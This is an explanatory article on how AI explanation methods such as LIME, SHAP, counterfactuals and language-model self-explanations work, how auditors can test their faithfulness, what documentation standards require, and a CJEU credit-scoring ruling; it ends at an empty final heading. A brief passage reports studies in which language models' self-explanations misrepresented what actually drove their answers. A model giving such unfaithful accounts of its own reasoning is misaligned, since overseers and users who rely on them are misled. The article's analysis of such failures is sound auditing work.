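# Disclosing how AI explanations are produced and testing them against inputs and outputs

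## What an explanation mechanism is and what it can be checked against

Explainable artificial intelligence develops methods for giving people reasons for the outputs of AI systems. Some systems need no such method. A lender that adds up points on a scorecard, for example, can print the scorecard. But the systems that predict best are often neural networks or large collections of decision trees. Nobody can find a reason by reading their internal numbers, so developers add a second method to work one out. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's rise to 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme to fund it and the European Union adopted the GDPR, a data protection law that made explanation a matter of compliance.

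The second method can be wrong even when the system it explains is right. This raises the questions of what a provider should disclose about how it produces explanations, and how an auditor can compare those explanations with the system's inputs and outputs. Here, a provider is the organisation that runs the system and issues the explanations, and an auditor is anyone outside the provider's team who checks them.

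### The model, the mechanism and the explanation

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns £30,000 a year. The model is the software that scored her application and refused it based on that score. The explanation mechanism is separate software, possibly from a different supplier, that takes her application, probes the model and computes a reason. The explanation is the statement in her letter that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The figures come from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed explanations of this form for automated decisions.

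The model and the explanation mechanism can fail separately. The model may refuse someone who would have repaid, while the mechanism accurately reports why. Or the refusal may be sound, but the letter gives income as the reason when the score depended on her debts. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) distinguish decision accuracy from explanation accuracy. They note that researchers had standard measures for the accuracy of decisions but were still developing them for explanations. Most of the technical literature calls explanation accuracy faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour for a given input.

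An explanation can be treated as a model too. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines an "explanation model" as any interpretable approximation of the original model. Afroogh and colleagues, working from a similar idea, object that when a model needs an explanation method, the explanation model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. If it were clearly and completely faithful, the original would itself count as interpretable and would need no explanation method. The argument seems right against claims of complete faithfulness. It has less force against a letter to one applicant, which only has to be right about how the model treats her application and others close to it, and an auditor can often measure that.

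### How the main mechanisms work

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imitates the model near one input with a short weighted sum. It starts by redescribing the input as parts that can be present or absent: the words of a text, the patches of an image or, for a loan, each entry on the form, either as stated or replaced by a typical value. It switches off random parts to make thousands of variants, runs each variant through the model and records the outputs. Then it fits a linear formula to those outputs, giving more weight to variants close to the original and allowing only a handful of parts into the formula. The weights of the formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

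$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ adds up the squared gaps between the real model $f$ and its imitation $g$, $\pi_x$ is the closeness weighting around the input $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on long formulas.

One demonstration of LIME used a model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist and classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME's explanation gave weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were atheist posts. The explanation was useful because it gave reason to distrust a model that looked accurate.

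Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME cannot explain some models well. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch of the image accounts for the label, and a model that is highly nonlinear near the input may have no faithful linear approximation there. They point out that LIME can estimate its own fit on the variants and show the estimate to the user, which is about the easiest disclosure a provider could make. They also call the method fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats that sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. If two runs on the same application can rank the reasons differently, the reasons in the applicant's letter depend partly on a random seed.

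SHAP also gives every feature a number, but it derives the numbers from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. An explanation of this kind, one number per input feature, is an attribution. The share of feature $i$ out of the set $F$ of all features is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

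Here $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the features in $S$ are known, and the bracketed term is what knowing $i$ adds to that score. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. So a feature's share is its average contribution over all orderings.

In an example with two features, A and B, the score is 0 with neither, 10 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 40 with both. A adds 10 to the score if it is added first and 40 − 20 = 20 if it is added after B, so its share is the average, 15. B adds 20 if it is added first and 40 − 10 = 30 if it is added second, so its share is 25. The shares sum to 40, as they should, because that is the score with both features.

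Even in this small example, an auditor could reject a correct attribution. Someone who reads "A contributed 15" might test it by removing A from the full application and expecting the score to fall by 15. The score falls by 20, but the attribution is still correct, because 10 of the 40 points arise only when A and B occur together, and the Shapley rule splits those points equally. A test therefore has to measure the same quantity as the attribution. The attributions alone also don't determine how the model behaves, since a different model that gave 15 for A alone, 25 for B alone and 40 for both would receive identical ones.

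Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form with three properties. The shares add up to the output, a feature missing from the input gets nothing, and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature never contributes less than before. Providers can overstate this result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the proof applies only once someone has fixed $v$, the rule for what the score is when a feature is "unknown", and that this choice has its own consequences.

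Part of the choice is the starting point. Attributions sum to the difference between the output and a reference output, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) describes as typically an average or the output for some baseline input. Suppose the bank's model awards two points per £1,000 of income. Our applicant's income can then correctly count for or against her, depending on the reference. If the reference is the average applicant, who earns £28,000, her income gets +4 and counts in her favour. If it is a just-approved applicant who earns £45,000, her income gets −30 and becomes the reason for refusal.

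The other part is how to fill in the unknown features. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP averages the model's output over the values that usually occur with the known ones. Under that rule, a postcode can receive a share of the score even if the model never uses it, because knowing the postcode changes the expected income. The common shortcut treats features as independent, which gives an unused postcode exactly zero. Exact computation is also slow, since 15 features make 32,768 subsets, so most software estimates the shares from a sample of subsets. One of Lundberg and Lee's sampling methods, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with a particular choice of weights.

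Gradient maps are an older technique, used mostly for images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of a class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to every pixel. They displayed the absolute values as a picture in which the brightest pixels are those where a tiny change would move the score most. This takes only one backward pass through the network. The raw maps tend to be noisy, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A later variant, Grad-CAM, uses a deeper layer of the network to produce a coarser heat map tied more closely to the class. Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps to locate objects, with a 46.4% error rate in a competition whose winner had 29.9%. That is respectable for a network not trained to locate objects, but locating the dog in an image does not establish that the network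 relied on it. A derivative also describes only very small changes. If the output of the bank's model changes only at an income of £45,000, the gradient for income at £30,000 is zero, even though income decides the case.

A counterfactual handles that jump well. It is a statement that if certain inputs had had other values, and everything else had stayed the same, the output would have been different in a specified way. To find one, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* searches for a changed input $x'$ that reaches the desired output $y'$ while staying close to the original:

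$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second, $d$, measures distance from the real person. Raising $\lambda$ step by step forces the search to hit the target.

The explanation then depends almost entirely on the distance $d$. The paper trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam (LSAT) score and their race, then looked for the values that would give each student an average prediction. For a white student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance produced a grade average of 8.4, which no student can have, and an exam score of 20.6. For the same student and network, a distance that scaled each feature by its spread in the data kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9. An applicant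 who receives one of these explanations cannot tell that another distance would have produced different advice.

Some mechanisms select inputs without scoring them. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together: a generator that selects a few words from a text, and an encoder that makes a prediction from those words alone. Training rewards good predictions and penalises long or scattered selections. On beer reviews, about 96% of the words selected for a beer's appearance were in sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance, compared with 81% for another method. That percentage measures agreement with the annotators. The argument for faithfulness is that the encoder receives only the selected words, although the generator processes the whole review before choosing them. Unlike LIME, this mechanism is part of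 the model, so a provider cannot add it later.

Finally, a language model can explain its own answer in what is called a self-explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that self-explanations are faithful, partly because the same process generates the answer and the explanation, with no special access to how the answer was produced. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a testable standard. When researchers insert a factor into the input, a faithful explanation mentions it if and only if it changed the decision. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models used self-explanations to predict what the explained model would do on related inputs, and for the best models the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.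 But some explanations in the same experiments were highly misleading. In one case, a model's explanation of its choice in a traffic dilemma no longer held once the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

### Causes that acted and causes that would have sufficed

Suppose the bank's model refused our applicant because of her postcode, but her income was also low enough to justify refusal on its own. A letter that cites her income gives her a reason that could have led to the decision but did not.

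TS 6254, an international specification on explainability (ISO/IEC, 2025), distinguishes a rationale from a justification. A rationale is information "based on which decisions are made"; for a single decision, it identifies causes as having affected the system's decision process. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision among the possible outcomes, with no assumption about which causes actually affected it. In the bank's case, the postcode is the rationale and income is a justification. Either one counts as an explanation if it is expressed in a way that humans can understand. The specification also allows that an explanation for an end user, such as a loan applicant, may put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. A provider can therefore use the word "explanation" in line with the specification without ever telling the applicant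 about the postcode.

Other sources use these terms inconsistently. Lei and colleagues call their selected words "rationales" and require them to be short and sufficient, but ISO/IEC defines a justification by its sufficiency. "Selected features" is the safer term for these words.

TS 6254 also defines behavioural accuracy, the match between the outcomes to which an explanation leads and the decisions the system makes. If the letter implies that the bank refuses people earning below £45,000 and accepts people earning above it, an auditor can count how often the model's decisions fit that rule in a thousand past applications. The definition doesn't include a formula, so this count is only one way to apply it. If low incomes and certain postcodes go together, the income explanation will fit most past decisions even if the model used postcode instead. To tell which one the model used, the auditor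 needs cases where the two don't coincide, such as a high earner in a postcode associated with low incomes, and may have to create them by changing an input. Such a deliberate change is called a perturbation, and most formal measures of faithfulness rely on perturbations.

### Correct, fair and safe

An explanation is correct, or faithful, if it matches what the model does, whether or not the bank should have made the loan. It can be correct without being complete. The law student's 34.9 was a correct statement about the network, but it left out most of what the network computes.

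Fairness requires explanations to serve different groups of people equally well and not to hide discrimination. A mechanism could fail the first requirement if, for instance, LIME's linear formula fitted applicants with long credit histories closely and recent immigrants badly, so that the immigrants got worse reasons even where the decisions were right. The law school network shows how explanations can hide discrimination. For the two black students in the published sample, the counterfactuals required a change of race, which exposed the network's dependence on it. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not mention race. Those three explanations were correct, but anyone who had seen only them might have concluded that race did not matter. The paper warns against that inference and suggests that large-scale statistics will usually uncover systematic bias better than explanations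 of single decisions.

Safety means that explanations neither leak secrets nor mislead people. Every counterfactual reveals a point at which the decision flips, so a competitor or fraudster who collects enough of them learns something about the model that the bank may have wanted to keep secret. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong, which makes a fluent explanation worse than none for someone trying to catch mistakes. The demands on an explanation also conflict. A fuller account of the model may be more correct but also leak more, and Phillips and colleagues observe that a detailed, accurate explanation can be useless to the person who receives it.

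### What an auditor can get hold of

How much of this anyone can check depends on their access to the system, and the terms for access are not quite settled. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), black-box access means the auditor can query the system and observe its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and intermediate computations, and "outside-the-box" access adds code, documentation, data and internal test results. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) requires less for black-box access, only possession of inputs, outputs and externally observable behaviour, and gives an outside regulator who arrives after an incident as the typical case. It also defines a grey-box level for companies that deploy someone else's model and have its logs and settings but not its internals. A bank that licenses its scoring model would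 be in that position, and would be issuing explanations of a model whose internals it could not inspect.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) finds that outside researchers often have only black-box access, while internal teams may have full access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that views on black-box access range from "necessary minimum" to "insufficient for rigorous audits", and argues that the auditor's data and computing power should be considered together with access.

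The practical levels of access for checking explanations are the published explanations alone, the right to query the model, and the model itself. An auditor who has only the bank's letters to applicants can look for contradictions, such as the bank telling one applicant that an income of £45,000 would mean approval but refusing an otherwise identical applicant with £46,000. An auditor who can query the model can resubmit the first application with the income changed to £45,000 and find out whether the bank's model would approve it. The right to query the model does not automatically include the right to query the explanation mechanism, and without that the auditor can test only the explanations the bank has already issued. An auditor who has the model itself can compute gradients or rerun LIME and SHAP. Even then, a mismatch with the bank's letter proves little unless the bank has disclosed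 its reference profile, distance measure, number of samples and random seed, because a different setting of any of these could account for the mismatch.

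## Templates and standards for documenting an explanation method

Suppose a bank scores applicants by adding their income, in thousands of pounds, to three times their years of credit history. Someone with an income of 40 and two years of history scores 46, and the bank refuses the loan. For a linear score and one fixed reference profile, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the gap between the applicant and the profile, so the calculation needs no sampling or approximation. The main reason still depends on which profile the bank chose:

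| Reference profile | Contribution of income | Contribution of credit history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50, 3 years | 40 − 50 = −10 | 3 × (2 − 3) = −3 | Income |
| Income 42, 6 years | 40 − 42 = −2 | 3 × (2 − 6) = −12 | Credit history |

Both explanations are correct. Their contributions add up to −13 and −14, the differences between the applicant's score of 46 and the profiles' scores of 59 and 60. An auditor who can query the model would confirm either one, since raising the income to 50 adds 10 points and raising the history to six years adds 12. The profiles score almost the same, so neither is an obviously unfair comparison. But if the letter gives income as the main reason without naming the profile, the auditor has no definite claim to check.

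*Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats this dependence as normal and objects instead to leaving the reference unstated or presenting one attribution as the only right one. The effect can be larger than in the bank's case. The paper cites experiments in which an all-zero reference and an average reference gave opposite signs for most features, with the same model and input.

### Documents that describe a method

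In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) proposed that every explanation method come with a standard sheet of 36 entries under five headings: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. They completed one for LIME.

The functional entries help an engineer decide whether a method suits the job. They cover the kinds of model and data it can handle, whether it explains single predictions or the whole model, how much computation it needs and what it assumes. On the LIME sheet, these entries include a detail that can't be learned from LIME's formula. By default, the software sorts numerical features into ranges before it samples, so an income of £30,000 might become "£25,000 to £35,000". To query the model, it then draws a random number from within each range. This makes the samples resemble the whole data set more than cases close to the applicant's, although LIME's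 weighting by closeness partly makes up for this. The random draw also adds variation between runs. These effects are a good reason to disclose the software as well as the method's name.

Operational entries describe how people will use the explanations: who the audience is, whether the explanation is a chart or a sentence, whether the recipient can ask follow-up questions, and whether the explanation supports causal conclusions. LIME's explanations do not support causal conclusions. Its weights also don't translate directly into advice, so an applicant can't work out from them how much more she would need to earn to be approved.

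Usability is the longest heading, with eleven entries, not all of which are useful to an auditor. Soundness means faithfulness. For LIME, Sokol and Flach want three measurements of the gap between the model and the simpler model that imitates it: near the applicant, near the closest point where the decision flips, and across the whole data set. Completeness is how far an explanation applies to similar cases, and LIME's explanations do not apply to other cases at all. Coherence is agreement with what the recipient already believes. People accept coherent explanations more readily, so they are more likely to believe a wrong explanation if it is coherent. A mechanism that gave low income as the reason for every refusal would seem coherent to most applicants, whatever the model based its decisions on.

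Under safety, the sheet covers what information explanations leak, how many explanations someone would need in order to copy or game the model, and whether explanations are stable. An explanation method is stable if it gives the same explanation each time for the same input and model. LIME may not be stable, and the sheet's remedy is to fix the random seed or sample deterministically. This makes an explanation repeatable but not necessarily correct. A bank that always uses the same seed could send the same doubtful letter every time, so an auditor who has reproduced the letter should also try other seeds. According to the sheet, LIME's developers gave no minimum number of samples that would guarantee stability.

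The validation heading has just two entries, for user studies and for synthetic experiments. LIME was evaluated with three of each. In one user study, participants used explanations to choose which of two classifiers would work better on new data. These results support LIME in general, but they don't establish that it works on a particular bank's model.

The same limit applies to the sheet as a whole. Anyone who knows a method can complete its sheet, which Sokol and Flach count as an advantage because no provider can block this by claiming trade secrets. Two banks that run LIME with different references and sample sizes could therefore hand over identical sheets. The template does allow a sheet for a particular implementation, with version numbers, but a bank would have to write that sheet itself.

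*Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) also documents methods, but its cards collect the results of published tests. (A saliency method is an attribution method, and the term is most common for images.) The cards cover ten attributes, drawn from 25 papers that introduced methods and 33 that evaluated them. Five describe how a method works, including whether it gives the same result on every run and how heavily it depends on settings. Two concern what people see: whether the map highlights unnecessary features, and whether the parts that look important are the important ones. The other three record whether the explanation changes when it should, after a change to the input, the label in question or the model.

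Faithfulness tests often don't separate these three kinds of change, and a method can pass one test and fail another. One of the people Boggust and colleagues interviewed studies fairness by inverting a sensitive attribute, such as race, to see whether the decision changes. That work needs a method that is sensitive to the input, because otherwise an explanation could mark race as unimportant while the model discriminated by race. A researcher who compares versions of a model during training cares more about sensitivity to the model.

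The study's hospital example of a bad setting is an entirely black reference image for explaining X-ray results. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, moves step by step from a reference image to the real one and averages each pixel's gradient along the way. It then multiplies that average by the amount the pixel changed. The reference is often entirely black. Black pixels in an X-ray can indicate a fracture, but they don't differ from the black reference, so their contribution is zero even if the model relied on them. A radiologist in the study worried that a software vendor might get such a setting wrong.

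The study's evidence that the cards help comes from nine interviews, four of them with people from the researchers' own professional network. The eight participants who had used saliency methods before had chosen them by popularity. With the cards, participants ranked the attributes by what their work required and settled on a method within minutes. This is encouraging evidence that the cards help people choose a method, but nobody checked whether the chosen methods gave more accurate explanations. The participants also disagreed about what was desirable. The radiologist wanted the same result every time, while a developer welcomed variation because it could reveal several sufficient reasons for one output. A provider can't settle that disagreement for everyone, but it can say whether its method gives the same result every time.

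### Documents that describe a system or a test

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) presents a sheet for documenting a whole system, including how it generates explanations. One entry covers veracity, meaning whether explanations match the system's actual reasoning. The assessor marks reliability as low, high or not applicable, and records the steps the developers took to ensure it. The paper also compares the sheet with IEEE P7001, a transparency standard from an engineers' association. In that standard's worked example, a medical diagnosis system, clinicians should be able to ask "why?" and "what if?", but the example doesn't cover how anyone would know that the answers are true.

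The sheet treats explanations that come directly from the decision-making component, or from a log of what it did, as more reliable than those from a separate imitation of it. By that standard, LIME's explanations are less reliable by default because they come from an imitation. An imitation can still be trusted if the developers test it, for instance by changing the stated reasons and checking that the behaviour changes.

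Winikoff and colleagues also suggest a test that outsiders can run, which is to look for two cases that the system treats differently, where the explanation of one mentions only features that are the same in both. With the linear score from above, an applicant with an income of 40 and ten years of history scores 70 and gets a loan. An applicant with the same income and two years of history is refused, and the letter mentions only income. Income alone cannot account for the different outcomes, so the letter is incomplete. It may still be true, because income fell further short of the profile (an income of 50 and three years of history) than history did. The test works against a letter that is presented as giving the whole reason, so an auditor should first find out whether the letter is presented that way.

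The paper applies the scoresheet to six systems. For ChatGPT recommending travel activities, it found no information on any measures to make the explanations match the system's actual reasons, and concluded that nobody could rely on them. A robot that plans its tasks and logs its choices got a high mark, although developers have to assemble its explanations by hand. A taxi-scheduling system needed separate answers for its planning component, which can explain its decisions, and its learned component, which cannot. The scoresheet is good at exposing such gaps, but a "high" mark is still the assessor's judgement. It isn't based on a measured error rate and is only as credible as the steps listed next to it. The scoresheet also has a box for whether explanations indicate how far they generalise. For example, salary might be the key factor in a loan decision only while certain other factors stay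 within a range.

Anyone who reports test results should also say what the tests can get wrong. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a template for documenting the tests themselves. It draws on eleven surveys of the field, which found, among other problems, different metrics with the same name and scores reported without the conditions in which they hold. Researchers who introduce a metric would state on the card which property it targets, what it assumes, when it fails and how it relates to other metrics. Unlike the other templates, the card also has an entry for "gaming risk", the ways an explanation method could score well on the metric without giving better explanations.

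Their completed example is a deletion test for images and text, which masks the features an explanation ranks highest, one after another, and tracks the fall in the model's confidence. A mechanism could get an undeserved high score by picking features that leave a bizarre image when masked, since the strangeness itself may lower the model's confidence. Correlated features can make a good explanation score badly, because the model's confidence holds up if it can use a duplicate of the masked feature.

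The template also has no entry for whether a higher or lower score is better. In the example, when an explanation is faithful, confidence falls quickly and the area under the curve is small, but the card describes gaming as achieving a high score on that area. "High" may just mean "good" there, and adding an entry for direction would avoid the confusion.

### What the standards require

Published standards could let customers and regulators insist on good practice. ISO/IEC TS 6254, the international specification that separates rationales from justifications, comes closest to treating the explanation mechanism as a separate product. It calls this mechanism the "explainability component" and has separate clauses on developing, evaluating and deploying it. It also distinguishes evaluating the component from using explanations to evaluate the AI system. The two are easily confused in practice.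 A bank that uses SHAP to find a flaw in its scoring model has evaluated the model, but may still not know how accurate SHAP is. However, the stated purpose of TS 6254 is guidance, so it helps auditors decide what to ask more than it gives them rules to enforce.

Two months later, ISO/IEC (2025) published 12792, a transparency standard that is now also a European standard. It sorts the information a provider might disclose into four levels: the system's context, the system, its models and its datasets. It has headings for intended uses, limitations, logging, environmental effects and working conditions, but none for the method that produces explanations. A provider could still document the method, because the taxonomy is modular and its model level has headings for hyperparameters (settings that the developer chooses), data used, functional correctness and dependence on other models. For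 example, a bank could document its SHAP software as another model and record the sample size and reference profile there. But it doesn't have to, and ISO/IEC lets organisations weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure. The German standards institute's specification on explainability, DIN (2023), explicitly lists "explanation documentation" among the qualities of explanations, next to fidelity and stability, and includes a step for validating them.

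ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), also known as TS 104 224, has firmer rules. ETSI is a European standards body for telecommunications. Its specification makes four items of documentation mandatory:

- a statement of the system's purpose and of the role of AI in it, in language a layperson can follow
- the source of the data, and how the provider verifies that the source is authentic
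- the purpose of each data source
- the party liable for correcting errors or maintaining each element.

ETSI strongly recommends a fifth item, the methods for judging data quality, including how the provider finds and corrects bias. The documentation must also identify which events the system logs. Each record must be detailed enough to show what triggered the event, and should include the time, the software versions, the hardware and the data involved. The designer must also publish the system's expected accuracy and the measure used, such as precision, the share of the system's positive decisions that are correct.

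Almost none of this concerns the explanation method. The specification has less than a page on explanation methods, which names a few and describes what they are good for but sets no requirements for them. A bank could therefore meet these documentation rules without ever testing the software that writes the reasons in its letters. It would only need to state that its system assesses credit risk, list its data sources, name a liable department, describe its logs and publish its precision.

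The logging rule might help a little. If the bank counts each letter as an event, the version of the explanation software belongs in the record. But the rule lets the provider decide which events to log, and ETSI accepts that recording every decision in detail could overload a system. The accuracy rule would be easy to extend. A provider that has to publish a measure of accuracy for its decisions could also publish one for its explanations.

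One of ETSI's examples shows the same omission. A garden camera identifies animals at night, and the specification suggests that a layperson could check it by letting a dog walk past, then a deer, which the camera should not recognise as any of its known animals. This is a sensible test of the model, but to test an explanation the layperson would need another step, such as covering the part of the picture that supposedly led the camera to identify the dog and running the camera again.

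### How much use these documents get

None of the four template papers reports how many providers have completed a sheet or card. Sokol and Flach supplied the LIME sheet and said others were on the way, starting with one for counterfactuals. Boggust and colleagues opened a public collection to which others can add cards. Winikoff and colleagues say that only they have used their scoresheet. Gipiškis and Kurasova completed one card and suggest that workshops, and later larger conferences, start asking for them. These examples are evidence that researchers can fill in the documents for methods and systems they have studied. They don't establish whether a company would do so candidly for its own product, since it has commercial reasons to leave the awkward entries vague.

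Lack of knowledge could hinder documentation as much as reluctance does. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) reports a survey on the use of explanation methods in which 41.9% of respondents did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 27.9% found it unclear how to choose a method's settings. Popularity was one reason 46.5% chose a method, and 11.6% had not evaluated whether explanations were correct but expected them to be, because they matched the respondents' expectations. People with these gaps could complete the descriptive parts of a fact sheet but would struggle with the parts an auditor needs most.

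Reporting an explanation method's settings takes little effort. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanation methods for models that read documents, reports many of its settings in a paragraph and a short table. It lists 200 samples or steps for LIME, Kernel SHAP and two related methods, and a reference set of 100 training examples for another. To repeat the calculation for that last method exactly, an auditor would also need the 100 examples or the seed that selected them.

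### A short disclosure list

A provider that won't complete 36 entries might complete seven, so the list below keeps the items an auditor needs in order to reproduce or test an explanation. It also draws on two reporting checklists. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) covers the software, the context of use and the cases in which a method fails. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) covers sampling settings, measures of faithfulness, and how far explanations vary with the reference and the random seed. The bank's entries are invented.

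| Item | What the bank might write | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Method and version | Kernel SHAP, with the software release and the version of the scoring model | *Evaluating Explainability*; Sokol and Flach |
| Reference profile | Income 50, history 3 years: the average approved applicant last year | *Local Additive Feature Attribution*; Boggust and colleagues |
| Sampling and random seed | 200 samples, seed 17; the top reason changed in 4% of reruns with other seeds | *Context-Adaptive Inference*; Sokol and Flach |
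| Grouping of features | Years with this bank and years with other lenders count as one feature | *Local Additive Feature Attribution* |
| Number of reasons shown | The two largest negative contributions | Sokol and Flach |
| Tests passed and failed | Each test with its score, its assumptions and the cases it got wrong | Winikoff and colleagues; Gipiškis and Kurasova |
| Known limits | Unstable for applicants with less than one year of history | *Evaluating Explainability*; *Context-Adaptive Inference* |

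Grouping inputs differently can change the main reason even when the model, the applicant and the reference profile stay the same. For example, the applicant with an income of 40 has two years of history, one with this bank and one elsewhere. The reference profile has an income of 48 and five years of history, two with this bank and three elsewhere. Compared with that profile, her income contributes −8 and her history −9, so history is the main reason. If the bank counts the two kinds of history separately, they contribute −3 and −6, and income becomes the main reason.

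The number of reasons in the letter also matters. If the letter gives only the top reason, a one-point difference between −8 and −9 determines which reason the applicant sees. If it gives two, she sees both income and history, and their order matters less. Credit law may limit the bank's choice, but the auditor still needs to know the rule the bank followed.

The list should include failed tests, because otherwise a provider can run ten tests and report only the best result. The bank need not publish every entry, since a published reference profile could help someone game the score, but the auditor should have the full list.

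If an auditor's own calculation disagrees with the bank's letter, the auditor can use the list to follow an order of checks from *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The auditor first checks that both calculations explain the same output and group the features in the same way, then that they use the same reference profile and the same rule for filling in unknown features. Next, the auditor repeats both calculations with many more samples to see whether the difference is only sampling error. If the results still disagree, the disagreement is real and the bank needs to explain it.

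## Credit decisions: what lenders must disclose and how one method holds up

Lenders can ignore the voluntary templates and most of the standards, but not credit law. In the European Union, a person refused credit by an automated system can demand an explanation of how the system used her data. In the United States, a lender must tell applicants its principal reasons for refusing them. Neither duty specifies a fixed method for identifying those reasons, so a lender can follow a careful, published procedure and still send a letter that omits the change that would help the applicant most.

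### A refused phone contract in Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, is the EU judgment that deals most directly with credit explanations. A mobile operator had refused a woman, CK, a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the specialist company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The company went to court and argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

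The company had disclosed a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about CK had received "equal weighting" in it. In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. There were also clear signs that the information was false. Her score indicated very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal implied that she could not be trusted with €10 a month, so the explanation did not seem to describe the logic that led to the refusal.

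CK had won, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although it had provided nothing new. She then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company should hand over. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
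- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information, so the company would have to provide a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers. This would test the explanation against inputs and outputs. If the company claimed that age and address counted equally, for example, the list might contain people whose scores could not have come from equal weights. But the check works only if the list also includes the data behind each score, which are other people's personal data.

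The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether information counts as "meaningful" under the GDPR only if the person can check whether it is accurate. It argued that companies could otherwise give incorrect information, making the right to that information useless.

### What the Court of Justice required

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a result such as a credit profile. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the company must explain this even if its system is complex. The right is meant to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without knowing the reasons for it.

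The words "actually applied" matter most for faithfulness. They seem to require what ISO/IEC calls a rationale, meaning the causes that affected the decision, rather than a justification.

The court also ruled that a company does not meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the automated process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. So the formula on the expert's list would not be sufficient by itself, even if it were complete and correct. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual, so an auditor who can query the model can check it.

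The court was less generous on verification. It answered the Vienna court's question about accuracy together with two broader ones, setting out what the company must explain but not adding a right to test the explanation. It noted that people can check the accuracy of their own data under another part of the same article. CK could therefore find out whether the company had the wrong date of birth for her, but she did not get the comparison scores that might have exposed a false account of the weights. The court did require the company to explain how it reached the actual result if that result differed from the one it had sent her.

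The court held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. An Austrian rule was incompatible with this requirement because it normally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

Under this arrangement, an authority or court could test an explanation without the company publishing its model. If it received the formula and a sample of scored cases, it could recalculate the scores and compare them with the company's explanation. The judgment does not require this check. The authority or court receives the material to balance the competing interests, and whether it also checks the explanation may depend on its expertise.

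The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the Court interprets the law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court, so the judgment did not settle exactly what CK should receive. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, responded to the judgment by notifying the trade body for financial service providers about people's right to information on credit scoring.

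CK brought her claim against the scoring company, although the phone operator had refused her. The law firm Pinsent Masons traces this to an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German scoring company. The court treated SCHUFA's score as itself a decision, because a negative score would inevitably lead to a refusal and because SCHUFA was best placed to explain it. This puts the duty to explain on the organisation that can rerun the model, whereas a phone operator that buys scores could do little more than pass on what its supplier told it.

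### The AI Act and the explanation mechanism

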